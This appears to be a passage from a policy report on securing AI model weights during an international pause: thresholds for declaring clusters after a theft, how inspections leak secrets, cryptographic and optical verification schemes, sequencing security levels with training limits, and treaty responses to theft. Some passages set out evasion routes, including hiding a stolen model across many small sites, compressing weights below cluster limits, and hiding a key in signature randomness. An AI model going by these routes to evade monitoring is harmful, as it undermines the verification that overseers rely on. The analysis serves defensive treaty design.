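China also makes its own AI chips. In June 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei would produce at most 200,000 that year. Huawei's Ascend 910C has 128 gigabytes of memory and reads it less than half as fast as a B300 reads its own, so the service for 10,000 users would need around 800 of them, or 0.4 percent of a year's output at Kessler's figure. American export controls can slow this production by restricting the equipment and foreign factories that Huawei uses, but only an agreement that includes China could determine which models the finished chips run.

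### Cutting the permitted cluster size after an escape

Members of a pause could respond to a theft by lowering the size at which a cluster must be declared. The MIRI draft sets this threshold at 16 H100s, and members can change it. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that the 1,280-gigabyte memory limit, a later addition, is meant to stop a violator from training one model across many small hidden clusters. The limit would nearly double the violator's costs and require five times as many clusters.

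Inference is much easier to hide than training. MIRI expects an illegal training network to need tens of thousands of clusters, which would have to exchange data and would need technicians who might report them. Four B300s are below both of the draft's limits and could hold Kimi K3 at 3 bits per weight, with room for about 40 simultaneous conversations. A thief could serve 10,000 simultaneous users from 250 such sites that never communicated with each other. The draft covers clusters "networked to perform workloads together", but inspectors who found one site would have little to lead them to the rest.

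After an escape, members could set the memory limit based on the size of the stolen model and how far they think a thief could compress it. The table shows the resulting limits for Kimi K3. Its figures for compression below 4 bits per weight leave out the small amount of extra data stored with compressed weights.

| Bits per weight | Size of the weights | H100s needed to hold them | Memory limit that would exclude them |
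|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,560 GB | 20 | 1,280 GB (the draft's limit) |
| 3 | 1,050 GB | 14 | 1,040 GB (13 H100s) |
| 2 | 700 GB | 9 | 640 GB (8 H100s) |
| 1 | 350 GB | 5 | 320 GB (4 H100s) |

A limit of 640 gigabytes looks like a reasonable first response because it would exclude a 2-bit copy but still let universities and small companies keep an ordinary eight-H100 server without declaring it. A limit of 320 gigabytes would require inspectors to deal with most of the world's AI servers, including many that could do little harm. Neither limit would stop someone from running one slow copy in ordinary memory, which the draft does not count.

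Timing would be a bigger problem than choosing the number. The draft gives states 120 days to submit their first register of clusters, but a thief could have a stolen model running within a day. Governments could prepare by registering smaller clusters from the start of the pause, without inspecting them, and agreeing in advance on what would trigger a lower limit. Inspectors would then at least know where to go after a theft. Owners of small clusters would have to do some paperwork and might face sudden inspections over a theft they had nothing to do with.

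## Would inspections make theft easier?

Inspections would probably make theft somewhat easier. An inspector is unlikely to walk out with a terabyte of weights, but would learn how a data centre is laid out, guarded and connected, which would help a spy agency plan a theft. Engineers could design checks that reveal much less, though most of the equipment for them does not exist yet.

### Why arms control is rare

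Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that arms control fails partly because inspections reveal more than whether a state is cheating. Someone who checks a military base for banned weapons also learns how to attack it. They add that fear of secret cheating, a common explanation, cannot account for the failure alone, because a state can always prove its good faith by letting inspectors in.

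In their model, one state might arm and another monitors it. The inspected state has to be open enough that its cheating would probably be caught. But if it is too open, the monitoring state gains more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the deal. An agreement with inspections is possible only if

openness needed to deter cheating ≤ openness the inspected state can safely allow.

If inspections revealed nothing except cheating, some deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

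Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup, so Saddam Hussein had good reason to keep inspectors out of his palaces. Inspections worked out better under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept them on its own soil. The final deal gave inspectors much narrower access. At one Soviet factory, a sensor at the exit could detect whether a missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

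By this reasoning, the conflict is worst when inspectors have to look closely and other secrets are kept in the same place. Both conditions apply to model weights. Forbidden research looks much like ordinary work serving customers from outside, so inspectors have to look closely, and a chip running a model has the weights in its memory. A leak is also worse because a copied model works as soon as it is loaded, whereas a spy who learns a missile's design still has to build the missile. Harack and colleagues call this trade-off the central political challenge for some AI agreements.

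Gan's model includes the resources that monitoring uses but not the security risk it creates. Gan's example can be extended to give a rough estimate of that risk's effect. In the example, each country gains 1.5 from keeping the agreement, so it will accept monitoring that uses up to that amount. If inspections carry a 20 percent chance of a theft that restarts the race, the expected loss is 0.3, which leaves 1.2 for monitoring. If deterring a cheat takes as much monitoring as before, the agreement stops being worthwhile at about month 12 instead of month 18.9. The true loss could be larger, because the victim would re-enter the race without its lead.

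### What the MIRI draft would show to inspectors

MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* lists leaks of sensitive information among the downsides of its plan. The code and data that developers would have to show before a monitored training run are especially exposed, because an inspector can memorise a clever method.

Inspectors might also change jobs. According to AMC Insights (2026), a publication from Uppsala University, inspectors of nuclear and chemical sites earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. These companies would like to hire most of the people qualified to inspect a training run, and either they or a spy agency could easily outbid the treaty body.

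The technical body's right to request checkpoints from monitored runs could give it copies of frontier models. New models trained within the treaty's limits would be weaker than the best existing ones, so sharing their checkpoints would carry fairly little risk. But the draft's definition of a training run includes post-training, so a developer that used more than 10²² FLOP to adapt its old frontier model would have to hand over the complete adapted model on request. The treaty body could end up holding the best models of several rival countries, which would make it a tempting target for thieves.

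The draft is also unclear about who could see these files. One article has the technical body pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China. Another denies parties access to models they did not train unless the owner agrees. Negotiators would need to state that the second rule takes precedence. Leaving checkpoints in the developer's building and testing them there would be safer still, and the draft already permits this at monitored sites.

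Besides stopping inspectors from carrying storage devices out of the building, the draft contains several safeguards:

- Technical staff would examine training data under supervision, with a log of what they opened and protections against copying.

- Sensitive facilities, such as military data centres, could have more automated checks and fewer visits by foreigners.
- For a challenge inspection of a suspicious site, the inspected party would have to approve the inspectors, and no party would face more than 20 such inspections a year.

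These rules would work well against carelessness but less well against an intelligence officer, who can note the guards' shifts and the names of unhappy employees without copying a file. The exception for sensitive sites is reasonable, but a government would be most likely to hide forbidden work at those sites.

### Checking the chips without seeing the weights

Cryptographers and engineers have worked on ways to prove a fact about secret data without revealing the data. Lawfare explains how this would work under a treaty. One side would run agreed code on its private data and show the other side only the result, with proof that the right code ran on the right data. Human inspectors, by contrast, have usually had to look at the sensitive material itself.

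The least intrusive checks use equipment outside the chips, such as the power sensors that Baker and colleagues propose for revealing undeclared work. A power reading taken once a second reveals almost nothing about the weights. Very fast readings are riskier, because researchers have known since the 1990s how to recover encryption keys from small changes in a chip's power use. Power readings alone also cannot show whether the chips did the work that was declared.

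The secure chips described earlier can provide more detail by signing a hash of a model's weights. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes safety audits in which the chips also sign a hash of every layer of software, from the firmware up to the application. Each party compares these hashes with those of the code it has approved and releases its data only if they all match. The parties also need to rebuild the program from its source code and get the same hash. Otherwise they know that some fixed program is running, but not which one.

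This arrangement could let a rival test a model without seeing it. But both sides have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and a flaw in any layer of the software could expose the weights. China could reasonably suspect that an American agency had obtained the signing keys from an American chipmaker, and the United States would have the same worry about Huawei.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* presents a design that doesn't need a chip both sides trust, and *If you can't trust then verify* explains it in plain language. A glass splitter with no electronics copies the light in every cable leaving the data centre. The inspecting side's computer receives this copy but may send out only hashes of it, and the operator recalculates each hash before passing it on. Later, the inspecting side picks some outputs at random. The operator sends the original prompts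 and the weights to a sealed room in the same building, where each side's computer reruns the work, and only a signed verdict leaves the room.

The number of checks depends on how much cheating the parties can tolerate, not on the size of the data centre. If 1 percent of the traffic broke the rules, the chance that 300 random checks would all miss it is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5 percent.

So 300 clean checks give 95 percent confidence that less than 1 percent of the traffic is forbidden, and 10,000 clean checks lower that limit to 0.03 percent. For a very large service, 1 percent is still a lot. OpenAI used roughly 850,000 H100-equivalents for inference at the end of 2025. If traffic is proportional to chips, 1 percent of that capacity could run about 27,000 research agents, and 0.03 percent could run about 800. The additional checks would take little computing. At the speed estimated earlier for Kimi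 K3, one eight-chip server could rerun 10,000 answers of 500 tokens each in under half an hour.

The design is at an early stage, though its developers think a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months. It suits inference better than training, since auditing a training run might mean repeating a long stretch of it on the whole data centre. The design also covers only results that leave through the cables. The operator could never let the inspecting side's computer leave the sealed room intact, because that computer would have held the weights.

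### How narrow should the link be?

The caps on outgoing data described earlier would also suit inspections, because inspectors need to get far less data out of a building than a thief does. At 40,000 bits per second, sending Kimi K3's 1.56-terabyte file would take

1.56 × 10¹² × 8 / 40,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10⁸ seconds,

or about ten years. The same link could carry 2,500 sensor readings a second at 16 bits each, which is plenty for monitoring power and temperature.

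The ten-year figure applies only if the thief sends the file as it is. If someone first compressed the weights to 1 bit each, the transfer would take just over two years. The parties should therefore set the cap for the smallest version that would still be dangerous.

A slow link does not protect a secret as small as an encryption key, which is typically 256 bits long and would get through in less than a hundredth of a second. A thief who already had an encrypted copy of the weights would need only the key. Even a signed verdict can hide one. Some digital signatures include random numbers, which the signer can choose so that they contain a message. The American cryptographer Gustavus Simmons discovered this trick in the 1970s while working on arms control verification. A single verdict could carry the key to Kimi K3's weights, although smuggling out the weights themselves this way would take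 more than 13,000 years at 10,000 verdicts a day. Engineers can close this gap by using a type of signature that has only one valid form for each message. They should also keep keys off every machine that the outgoing link can reach.

### Showing a rival that the weights are safe

Each side in a pause has a stake in the other's security, so each would want evidence that the other's defences were good. In its summary of verification methods, MIRI suggests that visiting inspectors could audit security as well as count chips. But an accurate audit of a badly protected site would list ways to steal the weights held there.

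Britain faced a similar problem between the world wars. Coe and Vaynman describe how it resisted inspections of its forces because they would reveal how depleted its stocks of war material were, a state one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". Governments with poor weight security would have the same reason to refuse audits, and those are the governments that treaty partners would most need to audit.

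The solution is to rely as far as possible on defences that still work when an enemy understands them, such as a cap on outgoing data. Suppose a state buys ten identical devices to limit the speed of its cables. Its partner picks five at random to take apart, and the state installs the others. If five of the ten were rigged, the partner would have a 1 in 252 chance of picking only good ones. If only one was rigged, the partner would miss it half the time, so a site should have several devices in a row.

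The Institute for Progress (IFP) wants American agencies to test their weight-security guidelines in a government facility. A demonstration site with no valuable model inside would also help diplomacy, because foreign engineers could examine it freely. Inspectors at a real site would then need to confirm only that certain parts matched the demonstration site.

Some defences depend on keeping details secret, such as the guards' routines and the names of people with access. For these, a partner may have to accept a summary from auditors it helped to choose. If the auditors find a serious flaw, they should give the operator a fixed time to repair it before they report the details. The partner would not know the details during that time, but it would be better off than if a third party's spies read the report before the repair.

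### Spying to verify and spying to steal

Since 1972, arms control treaties have protected "national technical means" of verification, which originally meant mainly satellites. Coe and Vaynman credit satellites with making some limits possible without inspectors. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but similar talks succeeded in 1972, after satellite surveillance had improved. However, satellites cannot show what model a data centre is running.

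The MIRI draft extends the term "national technical means" to cyber operations and intercepted signals. Parties would promise not to interfere with each other's use of these means or deliberately conceal things from them. That promise works for satellites, which can photograph a missile but cannot steal it. But a hacker who gets into a data centre to check for forbidden training may be able to use the same access to copy the weights. Read literally, the promise could even make it a violation for a company to lock that hacker out. The draft protects only methods consistent with generally recognised principles of international law, but governments disagree about how those principles apply to computer espionage.

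A rule that allowed intrusions for inspection but banned them for theft would be nearly useless, because the owner of a network cannot tell whether an intruder came to check or to steal. It would be easier to apply a rule based on location, under which governments agree not to break into declared sites that are open to inspection but give undeclared sites no such protection. Any intruder in a protected network would have broken the rule, whatever the motive, and owners could defend their weights as strongly as they liked. States would also have a reason to declare their sites. Agencies could still look for hidden data centres by watching construction, chip shipments and electricity use.

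This rule has a real drawback, because a government might do forbidden work at a declared site and fool the inspectors. Agencies would also break the rule when they thought they would not be caught. Its main benefit is that a country could keep foreign hackers away from its weights without being accused of obstructing verification.

A similar rule should cover human sources. The MIRI draft offers protection and asylum to people who report violations, and an employee might bring a copy of a secret model as proof. The treaty body should ask for the model file's hash and a description of where inspectors can find it, but refuse the weights.

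Governments that cannot settle these questions may leave the activities that are hardest to verify out of the agreement. War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, describes the talks on banning nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, and inspections offered assurance but also opportunities for spying. By early 1963, the Soviet Union would accept two or three inspections a year, while the United States wanted seven. The treaty they signed that summer left out underground tests, and both countries continued them for decades. An AI agreement with a similar gap might limit large data centres and training runs but leave out inference, so a state could run a stolen model without violating the agreement.

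## Should a pause wait until weights are secure?

Governments could stop training within months of agreeing to do so, but securing model weights against theft by a major state will probably take years. Some people would secure the weights before pausing, while others would pause now and improve security afterwards. The safest course is probably to pause now and require good security before training resumes.

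### The case for security first

A country that stops training while its weights are easy to steal may be holding back only itself. IFP comes closest to recommending that security come first, although it isn't arguing for a general pause. It puts the American lead over China at about eight months and wants to lengthen it, partly so that American companies can move chips from automated AI research to safety work without falling behind. A longer lead would also give Washington more leverage in negotiations.

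By IFP's estimates, the United States has about ten times China's AI computing power. Tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment could raise that ratio to well over a hundred and add several months to the US lead. Stopping unauthorised distillation might add about seven more months, according to an industry estimate. In the best case, the lead would exceed two years. But a single theft of model weights could erase it, and IFP thinks well-resourced state hackers can already steal them.

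Suppose the United States used its lead to pause alone, and China took as many months to catch up as it was behind. The lead would end when China caught up, or earlier if China stole the weights. The table shows how long the lead would last on average.

| Chance of theft per year | Eight-month lead | Two-year lead |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7.9 months | 23.5 months |
| 20% | 7.4 months | 19.4 months |
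| 50% | 6.4 months | 13.0 months |

Cutting the risk from 50 to 2 percent adds only six weeks to the short lead but more than ten months to the long one. Security is therefore worth much more to a country that is also extending its lead.

The problem with waiting is that SL5 may not be ready until 2028 or 2029, while IFP cites statements by the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic that put fully automated AI research at around 2028. If both estimates are right, the best protection may arrive after the models that most need it.

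### The case for pausing first

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues for stopping before anyone has trained a model that is dangerous to run, because a later agreement would have to control inference as well as training. Nobody can reliably predict when someone will train such a model. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, compares this to driving towards a cliff in fog, where the driver should brake because the edge is getting closer and they don't know where it is.

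Delay also makes a pause harder to enforce, because chips keep spreading. Scher warns that a government expecting inspectors in a year might use that year to build a secret data centre. A promise to pause once weights are secure would give every government similar notice, along with time to hide copies of its models.

The strongest models of late 2026 may already be past the danger point. That weakens the case for a ban that covers only training, but there is still reason to act quickly, because losing the weights of the next models would be worse.

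Suppose better security takes two years whether or not training continues, and the chance of a theft is 20 percent a year until then. The chance of a theft over the two years is 36 percent either way. The thief gets a 2026 model if training stops now, but may get one that is two years more advanced if it continues. But a model stolen during a halt stays at the frontier, instead of soon falling behind as it would during a race.

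Whether to pause or secure weights first therefore depends on why a stolen model is dangerous. If the danger is what the model can do, such as help design a pathogen, pausing first is better. If the danger is that the thief's model is better than everyone else's, the case for securing weights first is stronger. A pause would also make the security work easier, but only if competitors paused too.

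The MIRI draft estimates that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused, without enforcement elsewhere, the next country might catch up in a couple of years. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a MIRI research agenda, suggests that the United States could halt first and use its lead to negotiate, since making that sacrifice would show that it took the risks seriously. Six months is very little time to negotiate a treaty, given that the START I nuclear treaty took nine years of intermittent talks.

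### How could security and training limits trigger each other?

If a halt could start only once weights were secure, any party could delay it by protecting its weights badly. It would be better to start the halt on a fixed date and make security a condition for keeping weights and resuming training. A party that missed a security deadline would lose permissions, while everyone else's limits stayed the same.

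Others have proposed parts of such a scheme. IFP proposes defining dangerous levels of automated AI research in advance, then shifting resources to safer work if a company passes one. MIRI's plan has six stages but does not assign a security level to each. The sequence below combines these ideas with RAND's security levels, and its dates are illustrative.

| Stage | Limit on training | Security required | Move to the next stage |
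|---|---|---|---|
| Cap | No run larger than the largest so far | SL3 wherever there are unpublished frontier weights | After six months, whether or not everyone has reached SL3 |
| Halt | No new frontier models, and little post-training | SL4 for those weights within a year | At the deadline, when holders below SL4 must give up their copies |
| Long pause | The same, plus limits on AI research | SL5 for models that could automate AI research, SL4 for other unpublished frontier models | When members agree that training can restart safely |
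| Restart | Approved runs only | SL5 for training as well as inference | |

SL3 is a stopgap, because it mainly keeps out criminals and insiders. The halt needs SL4, since states have more reason to steal a model that will stay at the frontier. SL5 is for the few models that would justify a top-priority operation by a major state. This sequence also gives engineers the most time to work on the hardest problem, which is training a model at SL5.

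If a pause starts on a fixed date, some weights will still be poorly protected when it begins. Waiting until every party has secured its weights would let the least prepared one delay the pause for everyone.

Very secure sites are also harder to inspect. IFP wants separate data centres for verification and for SL5 storage and use, because some verification equipment gives attackers and insiders new ways in. Under this sequence, the strongest models could be kept at a few small SL5 sites while most inference ran in data centres designed for inspection. Members would then know least about the sites holding the strongest models, so the agreement should strictly limit how many chips those sites could hold.

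### Does better security make countries more willing to agree?

Better security can make an agreement seem less necessary to the country that is ahead. Scher and Thiergart note that strong chip controls and very strong weight security might preserve the American lead. The United States could then control frontier AI through its own laws, at least in the short term, without an international agreement.

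Improvements in training methods limit how long this could last. IFP suggests that the computation needed for a given capability may be falling at least tenfold a year. At that rate, a country with equally good methods and a tenth of the leader's computing power could match the leader's current models in about a year, or in about two years with a hundredth.

Better security at the leader has the opposite effect on the country that is behind, making an agreement look more attractive. A government that expects to steal the best model has little reason to accept limits on training its own.

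Gan's payoffs can illustrate both effects. Each country gets 2.5 from an agreement and 1.0 from a race, so each would accept monitoring that lowered its payoff by up to 1.5. If secure weights raised the leader's payoff from racing to 2.0 and lowered the follower's to 0.5, the leader would accept a loss of only 0.5 from monitoring, while the follower would accept up to 2.0. They could still reach a deal, but the follower would probably have to make more of the concessions, for example by admitting more inspectors.

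A leading country that fears its own models still has a reason to sign a pause agreement after securing its weights, because secure storage does not make a model safe to use. But a country that mainly fears its rival may lose interest in a deal once its weights are secure. The best time to negotiate may therefore be before the leading country has finished securing its weights, with the remaining security work written into the agreement.

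### Do hardened facilities weaken deterrence by sabotage?

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that states would keep to a voluntary moratorium, because militaries want many of the capabilities it would ban. They expect states to restrain each other by threatening sabotage instead, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction. A state that saw a rival nearing dominance through AI would disrupt the rival's project, and states that expected this would be discouraged from seeking dominance.

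The disruption could escalate from spying to covert sabotage and then to open attacks. Covert sabotage includes poisoning training data, corrupting weights, and interfering with cooling, power, or the software that handles faulty chips.

SL5 would block many of these covert methods, because an intruder who can alter weights can often copy them too. It would do much less to stop a missile or an attack on the power lines outside. A serious argument against hardening is therefore that a rival worried about a well-protected project might have to choose between doing nothing and using force.

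Hendrycks and colleagues think that securing weights against a superpower is implausible, and that attempting it would increase the risk of escalation. They propose protecting weights from terrorists and other rogue actors, while having major powers agree not to fortify their data centres. They cite as a precedent the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences so that the United States and the Soviet Union each remained vulnerable to retaliation. They also recommend building data centres in remote places, where a strike would endanger fewer people.

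Deterrence by sabotage thus needs security that stops criminals but not rival states, which is roughly SL3. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* asks whether AI projects will end up in that range. The range may be disappearing, because AI agents are giving criminals some of the skills that only states used to have. Defences that Chinese or American intelligence could get through may soon fail against a criminal group too.

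*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* adds that sabotage might stop working as each side repairs its weaknesses, and that leaders might not be willing to destroy a data centre in peacetime. A large training run gives a rival time to notice and act, but a small amount of post-training on an existing model might not. This is a particular problem if someone has stolen a frontier model and only needs to adapt it.

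*Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that deterrence works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it, and there may always be one who doesn't. It predicts that better chips and algorithms will make any such arrangement temporary. But it notes that racing risks escalation too, and that deterrence could give technical safety work more time.

Sabotage cannot destroy a file someone has already copied, which is its main weakness as a way to enforce a pause. If the United States and China left their weights exposed to each other, each might get the other's best models and could break out of the pause starting from the frontier. Once existing models are dangerous, preventing this is probably worth giving up some covert sabotage.

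The parties could agree on something to replace it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* asks what an acceptable version of "putting bombs under each other's data centers" would be. The mutual kill switches in the MIRI draft are one answer. They would let a rival shut down chips without killing anyone, though each switch would also need protection from hackers. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* also suggests banning data centers in bunkers or on submarines. This would keep the buildings exposed to attack without making the weights inside easier to copy.

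### What should happen after a confirmed theft?

A government that discovers a theft may want to hide it, especially if nobody else knew the model existed. A treaty should require it to notify the other members within about a day of confirming the theft. The treaty should not punish a holder that reported promptly and had met the agreed security standard. The notice should give the model's size, its main dangerous abilities and the hardware needed to run it, so the other members know what to look for.

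The MIRI draft's dispute procedure is fast by treaty standards. A state that receives a complaint must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, half the time allowed under the Chemical Weapons Convention. But a thief could have a stolen model running within a day, and investigators might need months to identify them. Measures that don't depend on knowing who stole the model should therefore begin at once.

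Tighter chip limits are the most useful of these. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body can immediately lower the permitted cluster size if waiting would be a security risk. The change expires after thirty days unless the executive council approves it, and the United States and China each have a veto on the council. If one of them had stolen the weights, it could veto approval and let the limit lapse. Emergency limits would be safer if they lasted a fixed period, perhaps a year, unless both countries agreed to end them sooner.

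A joint investigation would need the victim's access logs and a way to enter suspicious sites. Once the draft's council orders a challenge inspection, the host country has 24 hours to open the site, and officials can search people and vehicles leaving it in the meantime. This could succeed against a small state or a company, but the United States or China could block an inspection of itself. A treaty should therefore at least let other countries treat a refusal as grounds for more monitoring.

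If the investigators identify a state as the thief, Scher proposes responses that escalate from more inspections to sanctions, visa bans and asset freezes, with destroying AI infrastructure as a last resort. Sanctions would be hard to impose on a major power. Under the MIRI draft, the council can also require a violator to give up AI hardware. That penalty suits weight theft particularly well, because inspectors can count surrendered chips but cannot confirm that a thief has deleted every copy of the weights.

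Military action is harder to justify. The draft requires credible evidence of pursuing superintelligence, and possession of a stolen file might not meet that standard. An air strike could also destroy a data centre while leaving copies of the file elsewhere. A state that did strike would have to say publicly what it was targeting and when it would stop.

A treaty could also release its members from their obligations. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties gives some support for this, because it lets one party to a two-party treaty suspend or end it after a serious breach by the other. But a theft by criminals is not a breach by a member, and releasing everyone automatically would be a mistake even if a member were responsible.

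If a theft of weights automatically released countries from a pause, a government that is ahead in AI could stage a theft of its own weights to escape the pause without taking the blame. It could then resume training with its larger stock of chips. A state that really had stolen the weights would have the model and also be free to improve it.

Automatic release would make the treaty fragile even if every member were honest, because a single theft would end the pause for everyone. In the earlier example of ten holders, one with weak security, there is an even chance of at least one theft within about 2.2 years.

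The MIRI draft avoids this problem on paper. A country can leave the treaty if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, and a theft might qualify. But it must wait a year and give up its large chip clusters, so leaving would not free it to race. A major power might ignore those conditions, which is a reason to offer the victim of a theft a remedy short of withdrawal.

That relief should be temporary and should help the victim defend itself without restarting the race. For example, members could let the victim use its existing models more widely to find and repair software flaws, or return a sealed model from custody. They should keep the ban on training, because a country whose own model has been stolen does not need a stronger one to match the thief.
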